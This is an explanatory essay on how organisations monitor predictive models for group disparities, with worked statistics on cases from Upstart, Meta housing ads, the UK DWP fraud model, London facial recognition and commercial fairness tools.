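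In its second report, in November 2021, Relman Colfax found that Black applicants had a lower approval rate than non-Hispanic white applicants, by a margin that met both conditions. The comparison did not adjust for creditworthiness, so the firm treated the disparity as a reason to look for a less discriminatory alternative rather than as proof of a fair-lending violation. Such an alternative is a model that narrows the gap and still predicts repayment about as well.

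This two-stage design deals sensibly with differing base rates, because the search for an alternative directly tests whether the lender could reduce the gap with an acceptable trade-off. But the process is slow, and its results come too late if the lender replaces the model before the audit is finished. By the third report, in September 2022, the monitor had identified an alternative that would probably have worked, but Relman Colfax notes that Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete. The monitor could only recommend that Upstart apply the method to its current model and to later updates.

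The monitorship ended in March 2024. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center (2024), the monitor found no disparities in pricing and no evidence that the model's variables acted as close proxies for protected groups, but found approval disparities for Black applicants. Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected its proposed alternative model because it believed the change would reduce accuracy too much. Upstart said its own alternative could substantially reduce the disparities, but the monitor did not validate that claim, according to the joint statement Upstart published.

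The main question was how close an alternative model's performance must come to the existing model's. In its final report, Relman Colfax argued that the comparison should allow for uncertainty about how any model will perform. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* quotes the report's objection to a regime in which an alternative is never viable unless its performance exactly equals the existing model's.

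Suppose a lender tests two models on 10,000 approved loans each, and 8.0% of borrowers default under the existing model and 8.2% under the alternative. The standard error of the difference is about 0.4 percentage points, so the data do not show that the alternative is worse. If the lender rejected the alternative over the 0.2-point difference, it might be keeping a disparity because of noise.

But the same data also don't show that the alternative is as good. The 95% interval runs from 0.6 points fewer defaults to 1.0 point more, and an extra percentage point of defaults could be expensive. If the test used only 500 loans, almost any alternative would look comparable. The equivalence test described earlier would be fairer to both sides. They would agree in advance how much accuracy the lender should be willing to give up, then collect data on enough loans to show whether the alternative stays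 within that margin. Upstart and its monitor had agreed on what would trigger a search, but could not agree on what should happen once it found an alternative.

### Meta's limits for housing advertisements

When an advertiser pays Meta to show a housing advertisement to a chosen audience, Meta's software decides which members of that audience see it. The US Justice Department alleged that this step introduced bias by sex and race. In a June 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. According to the department, the system compares the people eligible to see an advertisement with those who saw it, and reduces the difference.

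A letter to the court from the US Department of Justice (2023) sets out the agreed limits. Variance is the earth mover's distance, which for two groups is the difference in shares. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and 58% of the actual one, the variance is 8%. Each limit came with a coverage target, the share of housing advertisements that had to stay within it.

| Advertisements and deadline | Sex, variance up to 10% | Sex, up to 5% | Race or ethnicity, up to 10% | Race or ethnicity, up to 5% |
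|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 impressions, by 30 April 2023 | 82.6% | 73.2% | 72.2% | 54.3% |
| Over 1,000 impressions, by 31 December 2023 | 91.7% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 61.0% |
| At least 300 impressions, by 30 April 2023 | 80.6% | 68.5% | 69.7% | 48.5% |
| At least 300 impressions, by 31 December 2023 | 90.2% | 78.3% | 80.1% | 56.8% |

An impression is one showing of an advertisement. The minimum numbers of impressions keep chance from dominating the results. If half of the eligible audience are women and the system picks viewers at random, an advertisement with 100 impressions will miss the 5% limit about 27% of the time. With 300 impressions this happens about 7% of the time, and with 1,000 hardly ever. (The calculation treats impressions as independent, which they are not if the same person sees the advertisement several times.)

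Chance also makes the limits harder to meet for race than for sex, because race has more groups whose shares can vary. With four groups making up 60%, 15%, 15% and 10% of the audience, random delivery of 300 impressions would produce an average variance of about 3.5%, compared with 2.3% for two equal groups. This may be one reason the coverage targets for race are lower.

The coverage targets allow some advertisements to exceed the variance limit by any amount. By the end of 2023, up to 19% of the larger advertisements could still have a variance above 10% by race. The targets also protect smaller advertisements less than the table suggests, because the second set includes the large ones. If nine in ten advertisements with at least 300 impressions had more than 1,000, Meta could meet the 90.2% target with only about 77% of the smaller ones within the limit. Advertisements with fewer than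 300 impressions had no target.

More seriously, the measure can miss the complete exclusion of a small group. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the eligible audience and the system never shows its members the advertisement. Their share falls from 5% to zero, so the variance is 5%, which satisfies even the stricter limit. The four-fifths rule would give a ratio of zero. The measure also starts from the audience the advertiser chose, so it cannot reveal an imbalance in the targeting.

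Meta estimated race from names and locations, with added privacy protections, and such estimates can hide part of a gap. The independent reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, examined how sensitive the results were to the privacy noise and to the probability threshold for assigning someone to a group. It also recalculated the variance of each housing advertisement in the first reporting period. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (July 2023) reported that the reviewer had verified compliance with the agreed standards. That result covers the first and easiest set of targets. The settlement was due to run until 27 June 2026. Meta voluntarily extended the system to employment advertisements, which the settlement did not cover.

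### A welfare model with disparities judged acceptable

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants of the country's main working-age benefit. The model flags high-risk requests, and staff then decide whether to pay. An internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic it examined, including age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

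DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares each group with the largest group of its kind on the share of requests that the model refers to staff and the share of those referrals that staff confirm by refusing payment. The second measure is the positive predictive value, with the staff's decision as the label. A ratio between the two groups counts as "notable" if it falls outside 0.80 to 1.25, which is the four-fifths rule applied in both directions. DWP also calculates a 95% confidence interval to test whether each ratio differs from 1.

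| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
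| People reporting an illness | Everyone else | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Every ratio except 0.97 was statistically significant. Even small differences are significant in a dataset this large, so which groups trigger an alarm depends mostly on the tolerance.

DWP considers a result good if the two ratios point in the same direction, because more referrals are then matched by more confirmed fraud. By this standard, it was satisfied with the results for couples, people with an illness and claimants under 35. It was not satisfied with the results for claimants over 45, whom the model referred more often even though those referrals were less often correct.

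Checking only the direction of the two ratios is a weak test because it ignores their size. Couples were slightly less likely than single people to be referred, but their referrals were only about a quarter as likely to be correct. DWP does not give the underlying rates, but if staff had confirmed 40% of referrals for single claimants, they would have confirmed fewer than 10% for couples. A couple's request would then have been about 25% more likely than a single person's to lead to a mistaken referral. On predictive value alone, the shortfall for couples was larger than the one for claimants aged 55 to 65, which DWP did consider a problem.

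The result for nationality shows how fairness measures conflict in practice. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to be correct as those of UK nationals, so the model passes a test of equal predictive values. But since the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, the share of their requests that led to a mistaken referral was at least 2.27 times as large. DWP's summary describes this as an inconsistency that calls for retraining. Retraining is a reasonable response to the burden on honest claimants, but the data alone do not show that a better model exists.

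The difference for claimants aged 66 and over was statistically significant, although they made up only 0.1% of the data. DWP advises caution because the sample is small, but a valid confidence interval already accounts for sample size. A better reason for caution is that these claimants are unusual, since they can receive Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after a transfer from an older benefit.

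Because the model cannot refer more than 100% of the oldest claimants, the ratio of 49 means that it referred at most about 2% of those aged 35 to 44. The rate for claimants aged 55 to 65 was 2.8 times as high, so it was at most 5.7%. The gap between these two groups is therefore less than four percentage points, and a monitor that allowed differences of up to 10 points would never raise an alarm about it. The four-fifths rule would not raise one either if DWP applied it to the requests that the model lets through instead of those it refers, because the ratio would be at least 0.96. When few people are flagged, an organisation should therefore say whether its ratio compares the rates of being flagged or of not being flagged.

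Age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by the Equality Act that DWP could assess, so the analysis left out race, sex and the rest. DWP tests a characteristic only if at least 70% of claimants have given the information, and too few of the people the model flagged had answered the optional questions. Some caution is reasonable when many people don't answer. If 60% of the people flagged had answered, and 10% of those who answered belonged to a minority, the minority's true share could be anywhere from 6% to 46%. But at a 70% response rate the range would still be 7% to 37%, so meeting the 70% minimum does not make the data reliable. The rule also leaves unmonitored any group whose members tend not to answer.

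The labels can also be wrong, because DWP counts a referral as correct whenever staff refuse payment. If staff wrongly refused one group more often, the model would appear to work better for that group. The department reduces this risk by not telling staff the risk rating or whether a request came from the model. It also mixes in a random sample of low-risk requests to estimate how much fraud the model misses.

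DWP concluded that there was minimal concern of discrimination and kept the model running, but decided to retrain it. It cited the fact that a person decides every referral, and the median delay of one day for referred requests that staff then approved. It also estimated that the model was about three times as effective at finding fraud as a random check. Weighing harms against benefits in this way should set the tolerance, but DWP did it after seeing the results. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record for the same system, gives two grounds for retraining, which are a significant fall in performance or a fairness assessment that identifies statistical disparities. The second ground is so broad that an assessment on this scale will nearly always meet it.

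The analysis appeared in July 2025, more than 15 months after the start of the period it covered, so a disparity that arose in the first month would have lasted over a year before anyone outside the department could see it.

In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model without further action. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that classified information from DWP provided assurance that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. That rules out direct use of nationality as a cause of the disparity, but a model can still refer one nationality more often if its other inputs differ between the groups.

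### Ten false matches in London

London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist, and calls a likely match an alert. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that between September 2024 and September 2025 the system scanned more than three million faces and produced 10 false alerts, eight of which concerned Black people.

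The force said that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalance was not statistically significant. The campaign group Big Brother Watch called it disturbing that 80% of the people wrongly flagged were Black.

Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of false alerts would concern Black people if the system worked equally well for everyone. Nobody has published that figure. The next table shows the chance of eight or more out of ten for different possible values of the share.

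| Expected share of Black people among false alerts | Chance of eight or more out of ten |
|---|---|
| 13.5% (their share of London's population in 2021) | 1 in 260,000 |
| 25% | 1 in 2,400 |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |

On a two-sided test at the 5% level, the imbalance is significant unless the expected share is above about 44%. The small sample alone therefore does not settle the matter in the force's favour, because ten cases are enough to detect an extreme imbalance, though not a modest one.

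The expected share could be well above 13.5%. If the force mostly deploys its cameras in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents than London as a whole, more of the people it scans will be Black. If the watchlist contains many young Black men, a young Black passer-by has more chances to resemble someone on it, even if the software is equally accurate for every face. A single poor photograph could also cause several false alerts, which would then not be independent.

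The police could narrow the uncertainty by estimating how many people from each group walk past the cameras. They delete the biometric data of people who do not match, which protects privacy but leaves no record of these numbers. Observers could produce a rough estimate by counting passers-by at a sample of deployments.

Suppose it showed that a quarter of the people scanned were Black. The false alert rate would be about 11 per million for Black people and 0.9 per million for everyone else, a ratio of 12. The 95% interval for that ratio would run from about 2.4 to more than 100, so the data would show a disparity but leave its size very uncertain. The disparity in who bears the errors would be large, but the overall risk to a passer-by would be tiny in both groups, with the two rates differing by only one in 100,000. The force reports that no false alert led to an arrest. Of the ten people,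 four were not stopped and officers spoke to the others for less than five minutes.

The force promised to keep the matter under review, and it could do this with the kind of bet described earlier, fixed before the next results arrive. If Black people are expected to account for 25% of false alerts, each false alert about a Black person multiplies the evidence by 2 and each other false alert multiplies it by two thirds. Eight false alerts about Black people and two about others would bring the evidence to about 114, well above the threshold of 20 that gives a 5% lifetime chance of a false alarm. If the expected share were 40%, with multipliers of 1.5 and two thirds, the same ten alerts would bring it to about 11, and the monitor would wait for more cases.

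The police also rely on a laboratory test. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the National Physical Laboratory found the system accurate and balanced by ethnicity and gender at the similarity scores the force requires for a match, at least 0.6 and typically 0.64. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that others have disputed the claim that the test found no statistically significant bias. Requiring a higher similarity score reduces the number of people wrongly flagged, but it also leaves fewer errors to compare, so a test with almost no false matches in any group can show that errors are rare without showing that they are evenly distributed between groups.

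The court ruled that the force's policy complies with human rights law. In announcing the ruling, the police reported 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in the previous year. At that rate, the force would need several years to collect 50. If the true share of Black people among false alerts were 50% and the expected share 40%, a test would need about 200 false alerts, or more than 15 years of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

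### What commercial tools compare

Many organisations buy their monitoring software. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) reviews such tools and finds that they generally raise an alarm when a measure crosses a limit set by the operator. The paper criticises the choice of these limits as ad hoc and gives an example with two groups whose scores have different distributions. At one cut-off, about 95% of each group receive a positive prediction, so the model satisfies statistical parity. At a slightly lower cut-off, the shares are 60% and 90%.

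Their own tool compares the whole distribution of scores. It sorts each group's scores from lowest to highest, divides them into equal bins, and compares the two groups' average scores in each bin. The method needs no labels and would detect a difference that a single cut-off hides.

The tool's operator must still decide how large a difference should trigger an alarm. The tool would also flag differing base rates as bias. At the hospital in the example, calibrated scores would average 10% in group A and 20% in group B, so the tool would report a gap even if every prediction were accurate. With ten bins, each average for B would come from ten patients a month.

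Amazon's SageMaker Clarify accounts for chance variation better than a limit alone does, because it raises an alarm only if the whole confidence interval lies outside the allowed range. This is stricter than DWP's condition, which separately tests whether the ratio is outside the range and whether it differs significantly from 1.

Suppose a group's relative likelihood of referral is 1.30, with a 95% interval from 1.05 to 1.61. DWP would call the disparity both notable and significant. Clarify's rule, with the same range of 0.80 to 1.25, would raise no alarm, because part of the interval lies inside the range. The data show that the groups differ, but not that the difference exceeds the tolerance. If the true ratio were exactly 1.25 and the sample large, DWP's rule would report a notable disparity about half the time, and Clarify's would raise an alarm about 2.5% of the time.

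Clarify's rule is therefore much slower to trigger for a small group. DWP's version is better suited to prompting an investigation, and Clarify's to supporting a claim that a model has breached its tolerance. Both can appear on a dashboard as a "significant" disparity beyond the limit, so an organisation buying a tool should check which rule the tool applies.

### The EU monitoring duty

The European Union's AI Act will require some monitoring of high-risk systems, which include many models used in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing, as well as AI in regulated medical devices. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must have a plan for monitoring it after it goes on sale. Throughout the system's life, the provider must collect and analyse performance data and check that the system still complies with the Act. The effort should be proportionate to the risks.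 An organisation that uses the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and report serious problems.

The monitoring duty sets no maximum disparity, significance level or minimum group size, so providers will have to choose and justify their own. They will also need data on group membership, which European privacy law restricts. The original proposal for the Act (quoted by Ghosh and colleagues) would have let providers process sensitive personal data to monitor, detect and correct bias in high-risk systems.

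An amendment to the law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed providers' duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.
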